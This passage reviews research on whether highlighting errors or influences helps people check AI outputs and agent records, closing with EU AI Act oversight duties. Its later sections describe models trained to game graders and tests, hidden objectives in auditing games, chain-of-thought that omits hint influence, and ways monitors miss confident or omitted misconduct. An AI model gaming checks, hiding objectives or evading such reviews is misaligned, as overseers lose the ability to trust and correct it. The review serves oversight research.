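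Error highlights were the only aid that didn't significantly improve decisions. They may still have helped a little, since their gain of 5.4 points was close to the significant gain of 5.9 points from written assessments. The difference between highlights and the table of questions was larger, with a $d'$ of about 0.8 after people used highlights and 1.5 after they used the table.

A likely reason is that the highlights marked Spanish words, which participants couldn't read. One complained that a tool that flags a word without explaining what it means is "so pointless". The back-translation and the table gave people two English texts to compare, so they could check the meaning. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about explanations, which is that people need a way to verify the answer. People who saw highlights also reported the greatest mental burden and the least trust.

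### Low probability and likely edits in code

Programmers can usually read and test what a model writes, so they are in a better position to use error highlights. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks. Each task came with a flawed solution from Codex, an OpenAI model current in 2022, which the programmers had ten minutes to fix. Everyone did one task without highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change.

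To find those tokens, the researchers first gave the same flawed solutions to nine other programmers, six per task, and marked a token if at least four of the six had edited it. They chose the threshold for low probability so that both methods marked about the same amount of code, roughly 200 characters over the three tasks. Any difference between the methods should therefore come from which tokens they marked.

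| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests that the finished code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked tokens that programmers changed | n/a | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were marked than when low-probability tokens were marked. Compared with no highlights, marking likely edits gave only a marginally significant gain in speed, but programmers also added significantly less code of their own. The differences in tests passed look large but could be due to chance. Marking low-probability tokens brought no benefit on any measure.

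The marked code helps explain this. Low-probability marks fell on new variable names and on correct words such as "if" and "return", where the program could have continued in several ways. In one task, Codex used "end", a command Python doesn't have, and gave a function the wrong name. The marks for likely edits covered both errors, but the low-probability marks covered neither.

In another task, the only mark for a likely edit was on an unwanted "0", and deleting it was enough to pass every test. The corrected code still failed in one rare case that the tests didn't cover, and no mark indicated the problem. The method also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers built it from other people's corrections to the same code. A working tool would have to predict corrections to code that nobody has fixed yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training one on the records that coding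 tools keep of programmers' edits.

### Coloured confidence in AI search

Low-probability marks did much better in an experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). Participants chose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. In a first experiment, some people used a search tool built on GPT-3.5 and others an ordinary search engine. The AI tool halved the time per task. But on one pair, it tended to report a car's cargo space with the seats up instead of down, and only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. Nobody who received a wrong figure looked it up again.

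In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool built on the older GPT-3, which revealed its token probabilities. Some people saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. Others also saw the remaining numbers in green. On the misleading task, 26% of people who saw no colours chose correctly, compared with 53% who saw only red and 58% who saw red and green. Both gains were significant. On two easier tasks, accuracy was high in all three groups.

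The colours seem to have worked by prompting people to check further. Among people who began the misleading task by asking for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 with colours asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without colours. Asking a follow-up took little effort, and the red colouring gave people a reason to think it was worthwhile.

These people had two large advantages over the programmers. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the misleading task. That first answer was therefore likely to be wrong, with low probability on the wrong numbers, and people could usually get the right numbers by asking a follow-up question. The experiment shows that people will act on a warning when it marks the error and they can easily check it. It doesn't show that token probabilities usually provide such warnings, and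 it didn't test what people do when the model gives a wrong answer high probability.

### Newer studies of uncertainty marks

Villavicencio and colleagues tested marks on AI answers without arranging for the errors to match the model's uncertainty. They asked 192 people, none of whom had a medical job, eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw uncertain words in red, with darker red for greater uncertainty. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw one score for the whole answer.

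The red words were intended as a warning, but they made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time instead of 67.4%. People accepted more right answers (88.6% instead of 82.7%) but also more wrong ones (57.3% instead of 51.7%), and their accuracy did not improve (64.8% with the marks and 65.7% without). One possible reason is that most words had little or no red, which could make the whole answer look reliable, although the study didn't test this. The researchers point out that the model's uncertainty scores were often too low when it was wrong.

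People who saw scores for each step opened fewer links and searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%, though they did not agree with the AI any more often. They seem to have used the scores as a substitute for checking. No version significantly improved accuracy.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of a model's output reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. This may be only a shift in response bias, meaning that people became more likely to reject any answer but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

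*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in AI answers about research papers to the evidence for them. Its 26 participants trusted the AI significantly less than they did with an ordinary interface, but relied on it about as much. *PaperTrail* suggests that some participants had too little time to change the AI's text much.

Warren and colleagues tested labels that showed the AI's confidence or its sources in a much larger experiment, with 5,151 people. The labels slightly affected how people first judged an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions about single answers and did not test whether people could find errors in them.

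### Confident errors

Every method based on the model's uncertainty tends to miss errors the model makes with confidence. Suppose a model was trained on many texts that wrongly date Marie Curie's prize to 1901. It may give "1901" a probability of 0.98, so the token's uncertainty score is only 0.02. Repeating the question won't help, since nearly every answer will give the same year. A network trained to predict the results of such repetition will also tend to give the year a low score, and a model that tags its own doubtful claims will probably leave this one untagged.

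A detector can catch a model's confident mistake only if it uses something the model lacked, such as a reliable source, a program that runs the code, or knowledge from people's corrections. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were likely to edit exposed Codex's confident mistakes because other programmers had already found them. A source helps only if it is right. If a model copies "Ankara" from a false passage about a Welsh football club, a detector that compares the answer with that passage will find nothing wrong.

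Published accuracy figures may not show how well a detector finds errors in AI text, because researchers define "hallucination" differently. Of 91 papers classified in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), 32 defined hallucination as a confident error, 36 as any factual error, 19 as output unfaithful to its source and 4 as inconsistent output. A detector that finds inconsistent answers well could still miss errors that a model repeats every time.

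Reviewers also can't find the errors that the scores miss by studying the scores more carefully. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. People still couldn't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones when the scores were similar.

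The danger grows if people assume that a tool has checked everything it leaves unmarked. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and concluded that they didn't need to check further. In the study of COVID-19 guidance, people whose translation had no marks saw the message "AI did not detect any errors". The message was true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the translation had no errors.

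An imaginary example shows how this assumption can lead a reviewer to miss more errors. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and a careful reviewer without highlights would catch 7 of the errors. A tool now marks 15 claims, including 6 of the errors. The 85 unmarked claims contain the other 4, an error rate of about 5%, compared with 10% for the whole answer. If the reviewer catches 95% of the marked errors but skips the unmarked text, they save a great deal of time, but the number of errors they catch falls from 7 to 5.7.

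More generally, let $m$ be the share of errors that the tool marks, $h$ the share of marked errors that the reviewer catches, $u$ the share of unmarked errors that the reviewer catches, and $a$ the share that the reviewer would catch without any marks. Highlighting helps the reviewer catch more errors only if

$$mh + (1-m)u > a$$

In the example, $u$ has to stay above about 33%, so the reviewer can read the unmarked text less carefully than before but can't ignore it. If the tool marked 75% of the errors, roughly the overlap that *SHAM-Bench* reports, then checking only the marked claims would catch 71% of them, slightly more than the reviewer caught unaided. With uncertainty marks, however, the missed errors would mostly be those where the model's confidence was highest, which may also sound the most convincing.

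Green marks could make the problem worse because they explicitly label the claims to which the model gave a high probability. Spatharioti and colleagues found no sign of harm from adding green to red, but in their experiment the model was usually right when it gave a high probability. A harder test would include wrong numbers marked green and count how many people still looked them up.

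## Whether the findings carry over to oversight of AI systems

In most experiments so far, people checked short outputs from models that are weak by current standards. People also have to oversee AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by searching the web, running code or editing files. An agent leaves a record of its actions and their results, often with its reasoning. A reviewer may have to decide from that record whether the agent made a mistake, ignored an instruction or misreported its work.

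No published experiment seems to have had two groups review the same agent records with highlights as the only difference. Any judgment about whether highlights would help therefore has to rely on the older studies and a few newer ones that come close to this design.

### The argument from classifiers to agents

A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. In the classifier studies, attribution highlights did not improve people's judgments of individual cases.
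2. They failed because of what they show, which is what influenced the model and not whether it was right, and because of how people read them.
3. Reviewing today's AI systems takes the same kind of judgment.
4. Attribution highlights will therefore not help people review those systems either.

In the classifier studies, highlights rarely helped much, but the evidence doesn't show that they never help. A few studies found gains, such as Qu and colleagues' study of film genres. Many used weak models, attribution methods of doubtful faithfulness and untrained online workers, so they may not have been a fair test of highlights. But better highlights and trained readers didn't reliably change the result. Highlights made by people did not help in Pafla and colleagues' experiment, and people with legal training did not clearly benefit in the contract study. The toxicity experiment was also large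 enough to make a gain of 5 points very unlikely.

A serious alternative explanation for the failures is that people may not have needed the highlights. Participants took about ten seconds to judge a toxic comment, so a highlight could save little time and reveal little they would have missed. An agent's record can run to thousands of lines, and finding the relevant ones may be most of the work. If this explanation is correct, we can learn little from the failures on short texts about whether highlights would help people audit agents.

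However, attribution highlights didn't clearly help people with longer texts such as contracts. They lowered accuracy in Kim and colleagues' article-matching task, even though people had to search three articles in three minutes. Highlights chosen to fit the question raised accuracy on the same articles. Long records probably make highlighting more useful, but mainly for evidence highlights.

The weakest claim is that reviewing AI systems takes the same kind of judgment. An auditor may be trying to find out what influences a model's behavior, for example whether it acts differently when nobody is logging its actions.

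*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models trained to follow hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. It sees ten facts about the situation, such as whether logging is on, but its rule uses at most four of them. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, inferred a rule and used it to predict the other 90. The researchers trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none.

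| What the auditor saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's continuation after "because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient scores for each fact | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Scores from relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Attribution was more useful than the model's own explanation when that explanation was missing or false, the situation that worries overseers most. It was also better at showing which facts the rule used. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised the auditor's score for naming the right facts (F1) from 61.6% to 78.4%.

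This is good evidence that attribution scores can contain useful information about a model. It is weaker evidence about human reviewers, because the auditor was GPT-5.1, which received the scores as data rather than as colours that a person might misjudge. The target model had only 2 billion parameters, and each input was already divided into ten named facts. The auditor also had a simulation task, and in Arora and colleagues' study, people who practised such a task with highlights gained little once the highlights were removed. Still, attribution may help with an audit of a model's general tendencies even if it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether one particular action was acceptable.

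### The nearest test on agent records

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Their 12 participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Each judged eight answers that an agent based on GPT-5 had found by browsing the web. They used the agent's ordinary record of text and screenshots for four answers and a new interface for the other four. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web themselves.

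The new interface highlighted passages in the text and areas of the screenshots, and linked them to a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The researchers prepared the highlights and the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. The counts below are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

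| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface. With the new one, they caught them faster but were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm. The new interface also combined the highlights with a checklist, a list of assumptions and links, so we can't tell whether the highlights caused the faster detection or the extra confidence in wrong answers.

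An earlier study by the same team suggests a source of the false confidence. Another 12 people judged agents' answers with one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with clickable citations, or a checklist. People caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. All three summaries came with highlighted screenshots, and one participant who accepted a wrong answer pointed to the relevant information shown.

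Some experts already work with agent records that have highlighted passages. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a tool that shows annotators a record in which passages flagged as suspicious by a language model appear in red. The annotators can inspect the whole record and reject any suggestion, and their decisions become the labels of a benchmark for finding errors. If the red passages draw attention away from the rest, the benchmark will omit some of the errors that the language model missed, and tools that miss the same errors will score too high.

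People did much better in a small study where they could ask questions about the record. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a research paper that described an AI agent's work on proteins. Eight people had an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the agent's saved records and an "audit agent", a chatbot that could search those records, explain decisions and rerun analyses.

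The people with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others. Of the 33 problems they reported, 14 matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group. The groups were tiny, and the one with the audit agent had more evidence as well as more help, like the people who received source sentences in González and colleagues' study of factual questions. Still, a gap this large suggests that reviewers of long records gain more from a tool that can fetch the evidence for a particular claim than from highlighting alone. Participants didn't always defer to the tool. One disputed an error it had reported, pointing to a figure in the paper, and the audit agent withdrew the claim.

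### How often the marks have to be right

A thought experiment applies the condition for error highlights in AI-written answers to an agent record with one bad step. Let $r$ be the probability that a tool marks that step. A reviewer catches it with probability $h$ if it is marked, $u$ if only other steps are marked, and $b$ if the record has no marks at all. Marking then helps only if

$$rh + (1-r)u > b$$

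As long as $h$ is larger than $u$, this is the same as

$$r > \frac{b-u}{h-u}$$

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Situation | $h$ | $u$ | $b$ | $r$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Reviewer still reads unmarked steps fairly carefully | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Reviewer skips unmarked steps | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Bad step looks harmless even when marked | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
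| Record too long to read properly | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The last row is the best argument for highlighting agent records. If a reviewer would almost certainly miss the bad step without help, even a poor tool is an improvement. A value of 0.1 for $b$ is plausible for long material, since the four people in Queen and colleagues' study who had only the paper and the code found one planted error between them. For shorter web tasks, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers using the ordinary record, close to the 0.5 in the starting case.

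The table also shows that marking can become worthwhile without a better tool. Getting reviewers to keep reading the unmarked steps lowers the required $r$ from 0.43 to 0.20. If the marks took no attention away from the other steps ($u = b$), any tool that sometimes marked the bad step would help, as long as reviewers caught that step more often when it was marked.

### Why nobody knows how often the marks would be right

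For a known kind of error, researchers can plant examples and count how many the tool marks. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define a closely related quantity for patterns in a model's failures. If $D_w$ is the set of cases the model got wrong, and $G$ is the set of cases that fit a known pattern, then

$$\text{coverage}(G) = \frac{|G \cap D_w|}{|D_w|}$$

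On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o failed at least a third of the time on one type of problem, which accounted for only 11.2% of its errors. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. A tool that marked only those types would leave most of each model's errors unmarked.

Calculating coverage requires a full list of the model's errors. Such a list is easy to make for school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer, but impossible for a kind of misconduct that nobody has discovered, because the undiscovered cases would have to be on it.

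Benchmarks for agent records have the same difficulty. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight language models could find decisions in a software agent's work that the user ought to check, along with the evidence for them. One part of their benchmark uses real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The models had to find the decision from the record before the objection. None scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures for these sessions, even when the researchers first organised the evidence into linked groups. Because every target in these sessions comes from a user's complaint, a model isn't penalised for missing a decision that no user noticed.

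*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of the failed agent runs it examined, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. This gives some reason for optimism, because highlighting could point auditors to such evidence in many records. But these runs were failures, not attempts to hide anything, and an agent concealing misconduct might leave fewer contradictions.

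### Rare failures, expert reviewers and disputed answers

The classifier studies contained far more errors than a reviewer of a good agent would see. Suppose one record in 1,000 contains misconduct, and a tool marks the bad step in 90% of those records but also marks something in 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 records, it correctly marks 90 and wrongly marks 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the marked records contain misconduct. A reviewer who sees more than fifty false alarms for every real case may stop taking the marks seriously, which would lower $h$.

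The same tool would be useful for deciding which records to read. If a team has time to read 5,085 records, a random selection would include about 5 with misconduct, while the marked records would include 90. So when failures are rare, a mark is less convincing to someone reading a record, but more useful for choosing which records to read.

Expert reviewers are better at judging a marked step, which raises $h$, but they are also better at finding bad steps without help, which raises $b$. If an expert has an $h$ of 0.95, a $u$ of 0.4 and a $b$ of 0.7, the tool has to mark the bad step more than 55% of the time to help, compared with 43% in the starting case. The evidence on experts is mixed. Expert quiz players gained more from highlighted question words than novices did, and translators with highlights corrected more planted errors, but professional moderators only got faster.

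Sometimes there is no agreed right answer for a mark to point to. In a first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The three participants who noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. One of the three also asked the agent to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that it had found only five of six, and decided that this was "probably good enough".

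Trained annotators disagree about agents' errors too. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators labeled the faulty steps in 50 failed agent runs with 1,373 steps in total. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some competent reviewers will therefore disagree with an "error" mark. Disagreement is less of a problem for marks that only point out a choice, such as "used the weekend price", and leave the judgment to the reviewer. Participants praised the list of assumptions in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface for this reason.

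Long records also complicate highlighting because an agent may later correct an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people looked for errors in the work of agents, including some that played the cooking game Overcooked. In three trials, they noticed an unexpected result but failed to find the first error because they had expected the agent to correct itself later. Marking that first error might have helped them, but marking every mistake, including those the agent corrected, would add to the clutter.

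### Following a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Highlights could show reviewers who read this reasoning which steps mattered. People seem to need that help because they are very bad at identifying those steps themselves.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple arithmetic problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 people a sentence from the reasoning and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it. Participants also saw what the later sentence would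 have become without the influential one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

One question shows why. A model was working out how far a runner sprints in a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

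An attribution highlight on that filler sentence would correctly show people an influence they could not have guessed, but it would not help them check the arithmetic. Highlights on classifiers were limited in the same way, because they showed what influenced a decision and not whether it was correct. The limitation may be more serious here because the influential text can be so uninformative. The study also doesn't show that people are bad at spotting wrong reasoning, since the models solved all of these problems correctly.

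A model's written reasoning may leave out what most influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, a model given the hint "the answer is 4" in a trigonometry problem invented intermediate steps that led to 4. An accurate attribution highlight on the question could mark a hint that the reasoning left out, which no highlight on the reasoning could do, so this is one of the better uses for attribution. Barez and colleagues note a criticism that such tests can overstate how unfaithful the reasoning is.

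The length of the reasoning might also affect whether people notice errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge 15 arguments from GPT-5, seven of which ended in a planted wrong conclusion. People caught an estimated 54% of the wrong conclusions in medium-length arguments, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. Each length had only two or three wrong conclusions, so the difference may come from those particular questions. The longest argument had 150 words, so the study provides little evidence about agent records, which can be hundreds of times longer.

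### What the model leaves out

Some misconduct consists of leaving something out. An agent might skip a test, fail to mention a bad result or drop a warning from its report. Highlighting cannot mark these omissions because it only colours words that are in the text.

People find omissions harder to spot than other flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI-written moral judgment, with an explanation, about a situation described in an image and text. Some explanations were sound, while in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. The last column gives sensitivity, calculated from the published percentages.

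| Explanation | Share of people who reported an error | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | n/a |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.7 |

People may have missed some omissions because the missing steps seemed too obvious to mention, rather than through inattention. The scenarios also had no settled answer that could have alerted people to a mistake. Still, the difference is large, and Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models produced on their own. People also reported errors less often when explanations were worded confidently (40.5%) than when they were worded neutrally (47.0%).

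Language models also tend to miss omissions, so a tool that relies on one to choose which tokens to highlight may not help. When asked a general question about errors, one model caught 31% of omissions. Describing the types of error in the prompt raised this to 79%, while false alarms stayed at 20% of sound explanations. When asked specifically about omissions, the model caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. This last change mostly made the model more likely to report an omission whether or not there was one, since its ability to tell the two cases apart ($d'$) fell from about 1.6 to 1.3.

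Queen and colleagues found a similar case in an agent's research record. The agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model, and had included a warning about this in its report. The researchers removed the warning. Three AI auditors with access to the full record all missed the change, because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

In the thought experiment, $r$ is close to zero for an omission if the tool can only colour text. The reviewer's chance of catching the omission is then about $u$. If marks draw attention away from the rest of the text, $u$ is lower than $b$, so highlighting would make omissions harder to catch.

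A tool can work around this problem by listing what should be in the record and marking what is missing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist had a symbol for requirements that the agent had neither met nor contradicted. One participant preferred the checklist to the other summaries because "it showed what it seemed to be unable to find". But someone has to know what belongs on the list. Another participant, who worried about whether the agent had searched thoroughly, said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

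### Outputs that a model has learned to make look good

Unlike the classifiers in the older studies, many of today's models are trained to get high scores from graders, which are people or programs that evaluate the models' outputs. A model can learn to produce outputs that score well even when it hasn't done the task. For example, it may write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

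This should make highlights less useful. A reviewer catches a marked step only if it looks wrong, and training may have removed the signs that a grader would notice. In the table of illustrative numbers, lowering $h$ from 0.9 to 0.6 raised the required $r$ from 0.43 to 0.75. If the graders worked with highlights, the model could also learn to make the highlighted parts look good. No experiment seems to have tested whether that happens.

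An output can pass its tests and still be unsound. For another part of their benchmark, Sun, Yan and colleagues made 500 changes to working software that each altered a documented behaviour but still passed every existing test. One change replaced a strict comparison of answers with a looser one, which would change the meaning of every score the program produced. Marking the altered line would help a reviewer who compares it with the documentation, but not one who only checks that the tests pass.

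### What auditing games show

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and then see whether auditors can find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known game with human players. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders would score highly. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective, and three found it.

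The three successful teams could examine the model's internal activity and its training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The successful teams' methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The data included documents about the graders' flaws, so a search could reveal much of the answer. The result is good evidence that people can find a hidden objective when they have broad access. It can't show which tool led to their success, because the teams used several at once and only one team lacked access. The study also didn't test attribution highlights on their own, and looking for a model's objective is a different task from judging one decision.

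Games with human players are hard to repeat because players who know the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the most successful tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although in one set of runs they raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

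Several tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool provided summaries of earlier test conversations. Investigators who read them questioned the target model about a third as often as those without the tool, and the tool lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%. These investigators behaved like a reviewer who looks only at the highlighted words, but they were language models, and stronger ones might do better.

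The results also depend on how researchers plant the flaw. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and the groups differed only in training method. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. One of the internal tools became more useful the more a model's abilities improved. A success rate from planted flaws is therefore an unreliable guide to flaws that arise by accident, and so is any estimate of $r$ from planted errors.

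### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't require highlights or any other specific display.

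The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A display that makes overseers more confident without helping them catch errors would work against the oversight Article 14 requires.
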